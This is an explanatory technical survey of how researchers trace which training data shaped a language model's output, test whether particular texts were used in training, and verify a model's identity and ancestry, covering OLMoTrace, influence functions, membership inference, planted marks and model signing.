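*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the first system that searches a language model's full training text while the user waits. The system works with OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The training data for one of them, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, contains 3.2 billion documents, totaling 4.6 trillion tokens.

Reading all of that for every question would take far too long, so the researchers built an index in advance. It lists every position in the training text, sorted in dictionary order by the words that start there. To find the longest match for a passage, the program looks up where the passage would belong in the list. The best match must be next to that place, just as the dictionary word that shares the most opening letters with a misspelling is next to where the misspelling would go. The program can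 find one place among a trillion by halving the list about 40 times.

After the model has answered, OLMoTrace works as follows:

1. It looks up the text that starts at each token of the answer and finds the longest match. It drops matches that run past the end of a sentence or lie inside a longer match.
2. It keeps the matches that are least likely to occur by chance, which are usually long or contain rare words. An answer of 458 tokens keeps 23 of them.
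3. It fetches up to ten documents for each match.
4. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search score that counts the words a document shares with the prompt and answer, and gives rare words more weight.

The first three steps took 4.46 seconds on average for 98 real conversations.

In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". OLMoTrace highlighted the words and listed training documents containing them, usually with a web address, so the user could judge whether the source was reliable. In another example, a step in OLMo's solution to a competition mathematics problem appeared word for word in the training data, so the model may have memorised it.

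To evaluate relevance, an expert scored the five highest-ranked documents for each conversation from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match in topic and scope). The top document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. After checking that GPT-4o's scores correlated well with the expert's (0.73), the researchers used GPT-4o to score documents while they adjusted the system. In the final version, the top document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. About 63% of the top documents scored 2 or 3, so more than a third were at best loosely related to the conversation. These final scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers also used GPT-4o's scores to tune the system.

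OLMoTrace needs the complete training data. A company that keeps its data secret could run it privately, but outsiders couldn't check the results. They would have to use membership inference instead, which tests only whether a particular text was used in training.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat a matching document as a cause of the output or as evidence that the output is true. The lack of a match is also only weak evidence that the output has no source in the training data, because small changes break up long matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival system on passages of seven tokens, but its ranking score was 30 to 45 percentage points lower on passages longer than 15 tokens.

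A similarity search can find reworded text. A program converts each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that documents with similar content have similar lists. Some developers build this search into the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, which can retrieve training data similar to any part of its output. But a similar document, like a matching one, may not have affected the output.

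### What if an example had been left out?

The direct way to find a cause is to remove a document, train the model again and compare the outputs. Doing this for each of 3.2 billion documents is out of the question. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics to deep learning in 2017, estimate the result from the model that already exists:

$$L_{-i}(\text{output}) - L(\text{output}) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\; \nabla L(\text{output})^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_i)$$

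The left side is the change in the output's loss if the developer had left out example $z_i$. A positive score means that the example lowered the loss and so made the output more likely. The right side has four parts:

- $\nabla L(z_i)$ is the gradient of the example's loss. It has one number per parameter, which gives the effect on the loss of a small increase in that parameter. It shows which way the example pulled the model during training.
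- $H$ is the curvature matrix, or Hessian, which describes how steeply the average training loss rises as the parameters move. Its inverse makes the estimated shift larger where few other examples hold the parameters in place.
- $\nabla L(\text{output})$ is the gradient of the output's loss, which shows how much the shift matters for this output.
- $N$ is the number of training examples.

Suppose a tiny model predicts how many days a patient should rest. It has one parameter for flu and one for knee surgery, and its training data are 80 flu letters and 20 surgery letters. The loss is half the squared error, so each gradient is the prediction minus the correct number. After training, the surgery parameter is 12, the average number of days in the surgery letters. We want to know how a surgery letter with 16 days of rest affected the model's loss on a new surgery patient who needs 14.

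The letter's gradient is $(0, 12-16) = (0, -4)$ and the new patient's is $(0, 12-14) = (0, -2)$. The curvature is 0.8 for flu and 0.2 for surgery, the shares of letters that depend on each parameter, and the inverses are 1.25 and 5. The score is

$$\frac{1}{100}\begin{pmatrix}0 & -2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.25 & 0\\ 0 & 5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\ -4\end{pmatrix} = 0.40$$

In this case we can check the estimate by retraining without the letter. The average of the other 19 is 11.79, and the loss rises from 2 to 2.44, so the true effect is 0.44, close to the estimate. Every flu letter scores zero because it has no effect on the surgery parameter. If a flu letter and a flu patient had the same errors as the surgery letter and patient, the score would be only 0.10, because 80 letters determine the flu parameter and each one has less effect.

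### What large models force researchers to approximate

The number of entries in the curvature matrix is the square of the number of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the matrix has 49 billion billion entries, making it far too large to store or invert.

The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that neural networks usually violate this assumption, and that the standard fixes change what the score measures. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore interpret their scores in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* as the model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a direct prediction of how the model would change if it were retrained without that sentence.

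Researchers use several shortcuts to make the calculation possible:

- Gradient similarity leaves out the curvature and compares the two gradients directly.
- K-FAC treats each layer of the model separately and builds its curvature from two much smaller matrices. EK-FAC adds a correction.
- Gradient projection multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers. Comparisons between the short lists give roughly the same results as comparisons between the full gradients. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, projecting each side to 64 numbers shrinks the gradient from 16.8 million entries to 4,096. TRAK and TrackStar are two methods that use projection.

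Trajectory methods follow the training run step by step, so they don't have to assume that it reached a minimum. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give this formula for the effect of removing example $z$ from step $s$ of a run with $T$ steps:

$$\eta_s\, \nabla L_T(\text{output})^{\top} \Big[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t)\Big]\, \nabla L_s(z)$$

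The formula is easiest to read from right to left, starting with the push that $z$ gave the parameters at step $s$. Each factor in the product describes how a later step shrank or amplified that push, and the last gradient measures its effect on the output at the end of training. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each step, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which on its own would leave the push unchanged.

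This version assumes a simple training procedure called stochastic gradient descent, but developers now mostly use AdamW, which rescales each update using earlier gradients. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW and compared both formulas with the results of retraining. At the lowest learning rates they tried, the AdamW formula raised the correlation with those results from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 and from 0.33 to 0.67 for Llama 3.2-1B. Higher learning rates and longer runs increase the error, and the AdamW formula reached only 0.28 for Llama at the highest rate. The error may be larger in full-scale training, which takes far more steps than these experiments.

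### Testing the scores by retraining

The standard test of an attribution method is the Linear Datamodeling Score. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, train a model on each, and measure how well the attribution scores predict which subsets make a given output more or less likely. A score of 1 means the method ranked the subsets perfectly.

The test takes a lot of compute because training has random elements, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Two models trained on the same subset will differ, so researchers often train five per subset and average the results, which means 500 training runs for 100 subsets.

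Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how much this randomness matters. If $\lambda$ is the variance due to randomness divided by the variance due to the choice of data, and $R$ is the number of models per subset, then

$$\text{measured correlation} = \frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda / R}}$$

They estimated $\lambda$ at 3.43 for a small image classifier and 0.39 for GPT-2. With one model trained per subset, even a perfect attribution method would score only about 0.48 on the classifier and 0.85 on GPT-2. Low published scores may therefore be partly due to noise in the test. Vary and colleagues corrected for this noise and reached the same accuracy with two to five times fewer training runs.

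Randomness in training also complicates what it means for a document to cause an output. If removing the document changes the output less than starting from different random weights does, the document's effect can be defined only for a particular training run or as an average over many runs.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, avoided this problem by replaying a single run exactly. They took three existing models and trained each on 512 further passages of 128 tokens. They then repeated the run 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time, and measured how the loss changed on 64 new passages. These are the rank correlations between the attribution scores and the actual changes:

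| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo-3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW trajectory method, full gradients | 0.85 | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| AdamW trajectory method, sampled gradients | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| TrackStar | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

The sampled trajectory method was also quick. It took under three minutes to score all 64 passages on the largest model, compared with almost an hour for EK-FAC. If the scores and the changes are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.63 means the method puts about 73% of pairs of passages in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. But each run had only 16 training steps and about 65,000 tokens, so the results are much better evidence about tracing a short round of fine-tuning than about tracing trillions of tokens of original training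 data.

Dai and colleagues tested large groups of examples instead of single ones. They trained five small models, each with 67 million parameters, on Wikipedia, and studied 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they set aside sentences that contained it and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest. For comparison, they instead removed random sentences with similar lengths and word frequencies. For every pattern in every model, accuracy after retraining fell further without the influential sentences than without the random ones, by a median of about 12 percentage points.

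Removing the sentences whose vocabulary best matched the test questions did less damage than removing those with the highest influence scores. This is strong evidence that influence scores can find causes a word search would miss, although it doesn't show that any single sentence's score is right.

The tail-patch test is an alternative that takes less compute. Researchers train the finished model a little more on the examples that an attribution method ranks highest, then see whether the output becomes more likely. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses this test and checks it against full retraining, but for only four outputs.

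### Testing with known sources

Researchers can also teach a model something from documents they have chosen, then test whether an attribution method finds those documents. The FTRACE-TREX benchmark, which *TRAK* (2023) uses, does this with real facts. Researchers fine-tune a model on a set of abstracts and select the facts it gets right only after fine-tuning. The attribution method then has to find the abstracts that state those facts.

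Invented facts give a cleaner test, because the model can't have been trained on them before. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on documents about made-up functions, each of which returns a fixed value. TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each function had one document describing it, but under 10% when each had 50 differently worded ones. EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. When the researchers added irrelevant documents in the same format as the test questions, TRAK found almost none of the right ones. BM25 did well throughout, but mainly because each function had a unique name to search for.

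Yu and colleagues traced the failures to the way these methods score a document. Usually only a few tokens in a document state the fact, but the methods average them with all the others. The usual loss also shrinks the gradient for tokens that the model already predicts confidently. For a token with a probability of 99%, it cuts the gradient by 99%. The researchers switched to a loss that avoids this shrinkage and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. With these changes, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods.

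The new loss also helped on FTRACE-TREX. Retraining the model without the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered its accuracy by 40% with the new loss, compared with 8% before. This suggests that some of the poor results for influence methods come from fixable details rather than the basic idea.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested attribution on models trained from scratch. They removed all the examples they could find of a grammatical pattern or a fact from a large collection of text, then trained one GPT-2-type model on the full collection and another on the reduced one. They studied only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the removed examples had apparently made the difference. The influence methods then had to find those examples. The table shows the best result in each case for the models trained on the most text, about 5 billion tokens:

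| What the model had learned | Share of the top 10 that were target examples |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| The word order of questions, and words such as "anymore" that need a negative | Up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, from a collection of openly licensed text | 35% |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | 26% |

The other results in the top ten may also have influenced the model. "The boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain "himself", but it could still help a model learn to match pronouns to people. For facts from Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Even sentences with only one name could have had an effect, because a model trained on many sentences about Paris may be more likely to give it as an answer.

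The results for facts are less certain than those for grammar. Removing the relevant sentences lowered the models' accuracy by less than four percentage points, so only 52 facts from one collection and 261 from the other were usable. The researchers also ranked examples by how much more they supported the right answer than a known wrong one. Without this comparison, the ranking was inadequate for two of the four grammatical patterns. Someone investigating a real output may not have a suitable wrong answer to compare.

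There is less evidence for large models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Ruis and colleagues on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. In that work, documents that supported a fact were among the 500 most influential only 30% to 55% of the time.

### Do different methods give the same answer?

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models and five tasks. The methods used word overlap, embeddings, gradients or the models' internal states. The researchers tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two randomly chosen documents another method would rank higher.

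Only methods of the same type consistently predicted each other with more than 75% accuracy, where guessing would be right half the time. Between types, only word overlap and embeddings exceeded 65%. A text search that takes little compute is therefore a poor substitute for a gradient method. The researchers compared the methods with each other and not with retraining, so the results don't show which type is more accurate. They warn that people could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

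### Debugging, credit and explanation

Attribution is most useful for debugging, because a developer can test what it suggests. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Coalson and colleagues traced toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents cut it by a third but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The scores had picked out common words and isolated odd tokens in harmless documents as well as toxic passages. When the researchers instead looked for clusters of influential tokens and penalised them during training, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten with little loss of fluency.

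Matlin and colleagues think developers should use attribution to learn which properties make training text useful, then choose new text by those properties. A ranking of documents applies to one training run, whereas a property could help with later models too. The main objection is that attribution takes a lot of computing power, and simple quality filters or small trial runs may work just as well. Matlin and colleagues report no new experiments and accept that their position fails if simpler methods do better with the same total computing power.

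Using these scores to assign credit is harder to defend. Suppose ten websites carry the hospital's leaflet, and any one copy could have taught the model its advice. Leaving out one copy changes nothing, so each gets a score of zero, although the ten together were essential. A method called Data Shapley averages an example's contribution over many possible training sets and would give each copy a tenth of the credit. This seems fairer, but it takes far more computation to calculate exactly, and it doesn't settle whether the hospital or the websites should be paid.

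Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors in influence scores could lead to unfair payments and unwarranted blame, and Yu and colleagues urge caution in copyright disputes. If a publisher complains that a model reproduced its text, a long exact match may be better evidence than an influence score, since anyone with the training data can confirm the match. Matlin and colleagues add that measuring a document's contribution does not give a developer permission to use it.

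An investigator can use text matches and influence scores to decide what to test when explaining a particular output. If the hospital's letter gave ten times the correct dose, a text search might find a web page with the same error, and a high influence score would give more reason to suspect that page. The investigator could then train several models without the page and several without a random page of similar length. If only the first group stopped making the error, the page was very probably a cause. This is practical when the suspect text comes from a small fine-tuning set, such as the hospital's own letters. For a large model's original training data, the investigator would usually have to experiment on a much smaller model and hope that it had learned the error in the same way.

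## Can an outsider show that particular data were used in training?

The hospital that published the wound-care leaflet may suspect that an AI company trained a model on it. If the company keeps its data secret, the hospital can't search the data or calculate influence scores. It has to infer from the model's behaviour whether the leaflet was in the training data, which is called membership inference.

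### A text the model predicts too well

A model usually predicts a text slightly better after training on it. The simplest test therefore measures the model's average loss on a text $d$ with tokens $x_1$ to $x_T$:

$$\text{loss}(d) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

If the model gives every token of the leaflet a probability of 25%, its loss on the leaflet is 1.39. If it gives every token of similar but unseen leaflets a probability of 20%, its loss on those is 1.61. The lower loss suggests that the company used the hospital's leaflet in training, but the leaflet may be easier to predict because it uses plainer words. A stronger test takes the difference between the model's loss on the leaflet and that of a reference model, a similar model trained without the leaflet. This removes much of the effect of some texts being easier to predict than others.

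Early results were encouraging. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tested models that sort records into categories, including some trained with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. They trained a program to judge from a model's predictions whether a record had been in its training data, and the program was often right. One dataset contained hospital discharge records, where a person's presence in the data is itself private.

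### When a date looks like membership

To evaluate tests of whether a text was used to train a language model, researchers needed texts that the developer had used and comparable texts that it hadn't. The WikiMIA benchmark treats Wikipedia articles about events from before 2017 as used and articles from 2023 onwards as unused. The best published test identified 43.2% of the used texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the unused ones.

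Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, beat that result without looking at any model. Their program labelled an article "used" if the latest date mentioned in it was before 2023. It identified 52.3% of the used articles at the same false positive rate, and a program that used all the words identified 94.7%. A good score on WikiMIA may therefore show only that a test can tell old articles from new ones. In a real dispute, such a test could wrongly flag an old article that the developer never used.

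The other seven benchmarks examined had similar flaws. One compared scientific papers from February and March 2023, and their wording differed even though they were only a month apart. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a term linked to a conference deadline.

### Was the signal missing, or were the tests too weak?

Results fell sharply once researchers removed such clues. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that had achieved a ranking score of about 80% on benchmarks split by date, where guessing would get 50%. In 2024 studies by Duan, Meeus and others that compared properly matched texts, such tests often barely beat guessing.

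Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, to find out whether better tests would help. They used one of the strongest known methods, which trains many reference models on random halves of a text collection. Each text is in the training data of some reference models and not others, so the researchers could compare the target model's loss on that text with the losses of both groups.

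With 128 reference models, the test clearly beat guessing, scoring between 54.7% and 69.9% on models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data. Doubling the number of reference models hardly helped. Of the 1,000 texts that the test flagged most strongly for one model, 287 were not in its training data. Repeating texts during training made them easier to identify. For a small model, two passes through half the data raised the score from 62% to 74%.

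### The matched-pairs experiment of 2026

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tested an established training recipe under unusually good conditions. They worked with the version of OLMo 2 that has 1 billion parameters:

1. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and how well an earlier version of the model predicted them.
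2. They tossed a coin for each pair to decide which document to use and which to hold back.
3. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the model's original training, replacing a small part of the data with the chosen documents.
4. They compared the result with the developer's own model, which had trained on the same data in the same order except for the replacements. This "twin" served as an almost ideal reference model.

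The main results come from 4,832 pairs where the chosen document appeared only once and a search had found no long passage of either document in the original data. That one appearance raised the probability of each token by about 2% on average, relative to the document held back. The chosen document showed the larger gain in 85% of pairs. But the gains varied so much between documents that few used documents stood out:

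| Test | Used documents caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| No reference model | At most 1.6% |
| Twin as reference | 3.8% |
| Twin, with an adjustment for noise in each document | 8.8% |
| The same, with a separate threshold for each type of document | 31.4% |

The method in the last row needs unused documents of the same type to set each threshold. Short posts from a question-and-answer site were much easier to identify than scientific papers.

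The problem is worse when few of the suspected documents were in the training data. If only 0.2% were, fewer than 1% of the plain twin test's flags would be correct.

Scientific papers were easier to identify when the model had trained on more copies of them. The test identified 6% of papers that appeared once, 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times, although each figure for repeated papers is based on only about 100 pairs. Developers who remove duplicates therefore weaken this evidence, usually unintentionally. Later training also weakens it. Documents from the first sixth of the run had lost at least 79% of their initial effect by the end, but the instruction training that followed preserved 89% of the average effect that remained.

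### Why a collection is easier to test

Dataset inference combines many membership tests to find out whether a developer used a whole collection. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the average difference within a pair was 0.0221 and its standard deviation was 0.0309 (both in units of loss per token). For $n$ pairs, the expected test statistic is

$$z = \frac{0.0221}{0.0309/\sqrt{n}} \approx 0.72\sqrt{n}$$

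One pair gives about 0.7, well within the range of chance. Thirteen pairs give 2.6, enough for an 80% chance of detecting the collection at a false positive rate of 5%. An accusation in court would need a stricter standard, such as a false positive rate of 0.1%, which requires about 30 pairs by the same formula.

Averaging across a collection of documents reduces random noise but doesn't correct a bad comparison. Scientific papers left out of training also became easier for the model to predict, apparently because it had trained on other scientific papers. This shift was larger than the effect of training on a particular paper. When the researchers compared 13 unused papers with unused question-and-answer posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. A larger collection would make this false result look more certain.

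### Can a membership test prove anything?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that most membership inference tests can't support an accusation. The accuser has to show that the test would rarely give the same result on a model trained without the disputed text. They could show this directly by training many such models, but outsiders don't know the rest of the data or the training method, and couldn't afford the computing power. They have to estimate this false positive rate from other texts instead.

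Texts published after the model's training differ from earlier texts in date and subject. Texts from just before and just after the developer's stated cutoff date are more alike, but they can't settle a dispute about older work. The developer may also have collected texts from their source long before the cutoff, or added newer data without announcing it.

Another proposal is to test whether a model predicts a published text better than its author's unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publication changes the rest of the web. Suppose J. K. Rowling had chosen "Harry Potter" over "Leo Osborne" at random. A model trained on reviews and fan pages, but not on the books, would still predict the Harry Potter version better. They are also not persuaded by ChatGPT's ability to summarise books, which authors cited when they sued OpenAI, because the model could have learned the plots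 from Wikipedia.

One reply is to control the error rate for a set of documents. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, rank each suspect document's score among the scores of documents known not to be in the training data. They then select suspects so that the expected share of false identifications stays below a chosen limit. In one test with a 5% limit, the actual share was 4.9%, compared with 13.1% for an earlier method.

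The guarantee assumes that the known unseen documents resemble the suspect documents that were not used in training, and Zhang and colleagues dispute this assumption. That test also used WikiMIA, where all the unused articles are recent. When Banaei and colleagues applied a similar selection to their matched documents, half of which the model had trained on, the noise-adjusted twin test identified only about 54 of the 4,832 used documents. Selecting within each type of document separately raised this to 1,265, but that included only 48 of the 1,982 full scientific papers.

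A better reply is that outsiders can sometimes obtain a good reference model. OLMo's developer also published a model trained on the same data in a different order. Using that model as the reference, Banaei and colleagues needed 14 pairs instead of 13. When their only reference was the version from before the final stage of training, they needed 87. The objection is therefore much weaker for a collection used to train an open model with a published recipe, but it remains strong for a closed commercial model, because nobody outside the company can build a close reference.

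Even a test that correctly detects that a text was used in training may not show which copy was used. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag unused records that closely resemble used ones, and described how a company could use this to discredit an auditor in court. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) concludes that a positive score from the model alone can't prove a claim about an individual record. If ten websites carry the hospital's leaflet, the test can't show which one the company copied it from, and a licence dispute may depend on that.

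### When the model reproduces the text

Near-verbatim reproduction is much stronger evidence. If the hospital gives a model the first sentence of an unusual leaflet and the model writes the next three word for word, coincidence is a poor explanation. Zhang and colleagues approximate the false positive rate as

$$\text{false positive rate} \lesssim \frac{\text{number of prompts tried}}{\text{number of plausible continuations}}$$

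If each of the next 50 tokens had just two plausible options, there would be about $10^{15}$ possible continuations. The chance of an accidental match in 1,000 prompts would be about one in a trillion. This estimate assumes that all the continuations are about equally likely, so it doesn't apply to a stock phrase or a number sequence. The prompt also mustn't contain the continuation, and the tester has to rule out that the system looked up the text online.

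The New York Times relied on this kind of evidence in its lawsuit against OpenAI. In one example, ChatGPT continued the opening of a Times article about Russian bounties with the newspaper's own words. This is good evidence that the model trained on those words, though it could have learned them from a copy on another site.

A model's failure to reproduce a text is very weak evidence that it wasn't trained on that text. Hayes and colleagues estimated how many attempts it would take to make a model write out each of the 713 training texts that their test had correctly flagged among its top 1,000. Even the easiest would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

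### Marks planted in advance

An owner who plans ahead can put a mark in the data before publishing it and later test the model for that mark. There are several kinds:

- **Unique strings.** The owner adds a random code, for example in a part of a web page that crawlers read but visitors don't see.
- **Imperceptible changes.** The owner rewords sentences slightly, swaps letters for lookalikes or inserts invisible characters. Rewording can introduce errors, which would be a serious drawback in medical advice.
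- **Watermarked text.** The owner publishes text that favours certain words according to a secret key. A model trained on enough of it will favour those words too, so the owner can look for the watermark in the model's own output.

Zhang and colleagues cite work in which Sander and others detected the trace of a watermark with high confidence when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark. An owner's text could realistically make up 5% of a small fine-tuning set, but 5% of a training set of 4.6 trillion tokens would be 230 billion tokens, far more than most owners could publish.

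Random choice solves the problem of the comparison set. The hospital could proceed as follows:

1. It generates 1,000 random codes, picks one by lot and records the choice with a third party.
2. It publishes that code in its leaflets and keeps the other 999 secret.
3. Later, it measures the suspect model's loss on all 1,000 codes.
4. It claims that the company used the leaflets only if the published code has the lowest loss.

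If the company didn't use the leaflets, the published code is no more likely to come first than any other, so the chance of a false accusation is one in 1,000. In general, if the owner accepts any of the top $k$ places among $N$ candidates, then

$$\text{false positive rate} \le \frac{k}{N}$$

The hospital doesn't need to retrain the model or know anything about the other training data. The calculation is valid only if the published code has no effect on other pages, so a meaningless code is better than a memorable phrase. If another website copies the leaflet with the code, a positive result no longer shows that the company took it from the hospital.

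### Auditing a fine-tuned model

Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, detected whether a model had been trained on marked documents through an ordinary chat interface. Each mark is a sequence of invisible characters in two parts, a cue and a reply, which they repeat throughout a document. To audit a model, they give it text containing the cue and check whether it produces the reply. They then repeat the test with marks they never published.

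Researchers fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters on blog posts, poems and news articles. Each training set usually had 1,000 documents, of which 40 to 60 (4% to 6%) carried a given mark. The audit detected the mark in 29 of 30 cases (96.7%). No unused mark produced its reply in more than 100,000 attempts. The audit compared each published mark with only 99 unused ones, so it guarantees a false positive rate of at most 1%, although the observed rate was zero.

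The number of marked documents mattered more than their share. For one model trained on news, 4% of prompts produced the reply when 30 articles carried the mark, and 77% did when 50 carried it. Adding unmarked documents had no consistent effect, even when the marked share fell to 0.25%. This is encouraging for an owner with a few dozen documents, but the researchers tested only a common form of fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on to the model. They don't claim that the method works for a large model's original training.

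A newer proposal, *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026), reports a ranking score above 86% even after complete paraphrasing, because some of its marks affect the topics a model writes about, not just its wording. However, the paper takes its detection strengths from earlier literature, so this figure is weaker evidence than an audit of a model trained on marked documents would be.

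### Filtering, paraphrase and restricted access

Li and colleagues' marks survived six standard data-cleaning pipelines, but a developer who knows about them can filter them out, and extensive rewriting also removes them. Filtering makes the audit miss more cases but doesn't increase the risk of a false accusation. A malicious outsider could increase that risk by planting a known mark in unrelated data, a problem the researchers leave to future work.

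Paraphrase also weakens tests that don't use marks. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on either original texts or paraphrases with the same meaning. They ran nine membership tests on these models using the original wording. The signal found after training on the originals fell sharply after training on the paraphrases, though some remained in certain settings. The researchers conclude that such tests are not enough on their own for a copyright case against a company that might disguise its data. An honest company can cause the same problem by training on synthetic rewrites.

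Most membership tests need the probability the model assigns to each token, which many commercial services don't reveal. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that earlier dataset tests become much less accurate when they can use only the model's written output. It proposes fine-tuning the suspect model on the data in question and measuring how far its output shifts, because the shift is larger if the model was originally trained on that data. But an outsider can do this only if the provider lets customers fine-tune the model.

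## Can a model be identified and its ancestry tested?

A hospital that downloads a language model may want to check that the file is the one the developer published. A developer may suspect that a rival's new model is an altered copy of its own. A customer who pays for a model online may wonder whether the provider is running a cheaper one instead. The available tests depend on whether the investigator has the file, the weights of two models, or only answers from an online service.

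### What a signature on the weights proves

A model signature in the OpenSSF format covers a list of hashes, one for each file in the package. These files can include the model's weights, its settings and the program that splits text into tokens. Maruseac and colleagues keep the signature in a separate file so that publishers don't have to repackage their models. The hospital can check the signature after downloading the package.

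The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the weights before publication. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) also advises users to verify the signature again just before loading the model.

A valid signature identifies the publisher and the exact files, but CoSAI cautions that it doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. If the developer unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data, the signature would still be valid.

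The chip company NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF reports that Google's model hub Kaggle has also integrated the format.

### Compressed copies

Many people who run models on their own computers download a quantized copy instead of the files the developer signed. A quantized copy stores each weight with fewer bits, so it takes up less memory. Someone other than the developer usually makes the copy. That person can sign it, but the signature doesn't show that the copy is faithful to the original.

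A user could check a quantized model's origin by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantized models on Hugging Face. The original material was available for 148 of them, but none recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion exactly. The file format has no field for the software environment, which affects rounding.

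The researchers then tried to reproduce files from four of the collections. They couldn't reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published information alone. After working out two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another.

This problem seems fixable with little loss in performance. One compiler setting made the results identical on every platform tested, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 0.06%. Without such a setting, honest copies differ slightly, which can mask tampering. Liu and Tsai found that random changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights could pass as rounding, and their statistical test missed a targeted change entirely. Even an exact match offers no protection if the original weights were malicious.

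### Were two models trained independently?

Developers often start from someone else's model, but only 29.6% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face have a declared parent, according to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026). Anyone who has the weights of two models can test whether they are related without relying on what the developers declare.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests the null hypothesis that two models began training from separate random weights. The test uses the order of the hidden units in each layer. A layer contains thousands of these units, each of which computes one number. Swapping two units, along with their connections, doesn't change the model's output, so the seventh unit in one model is no more likely to resemble the seventh unit in an independent model than to resemble the eighth. Fine-tuning normally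 leaves the units in their places, so units in the same position in a model and its descendant still resemble each other.

The test has four steps:

1. It pairs the units of one model's layer with the most similar units of the other's, using each unit once.
2. It measures how well the positions of the paired units agree.
3. It calculates a p-value, the probability of at least this much agreement if the models were independent.
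4. It combines the p-values from all the layers.

If $\pi(i)$ is the position of the unit paired with unit $i$, and the layer has $h$ units, the agreement is

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h}(\pi(i)-i)^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

Suppose a layer has five units, and the test pairs the first three with their counterparts but swaps the last two. The squared differences in position sum to 2, so $r = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. Only five of the 120 possible pairings agree at least this well, so the p-value is about 4%. With thousands of units, this much agreement would be practically impossible by chance.

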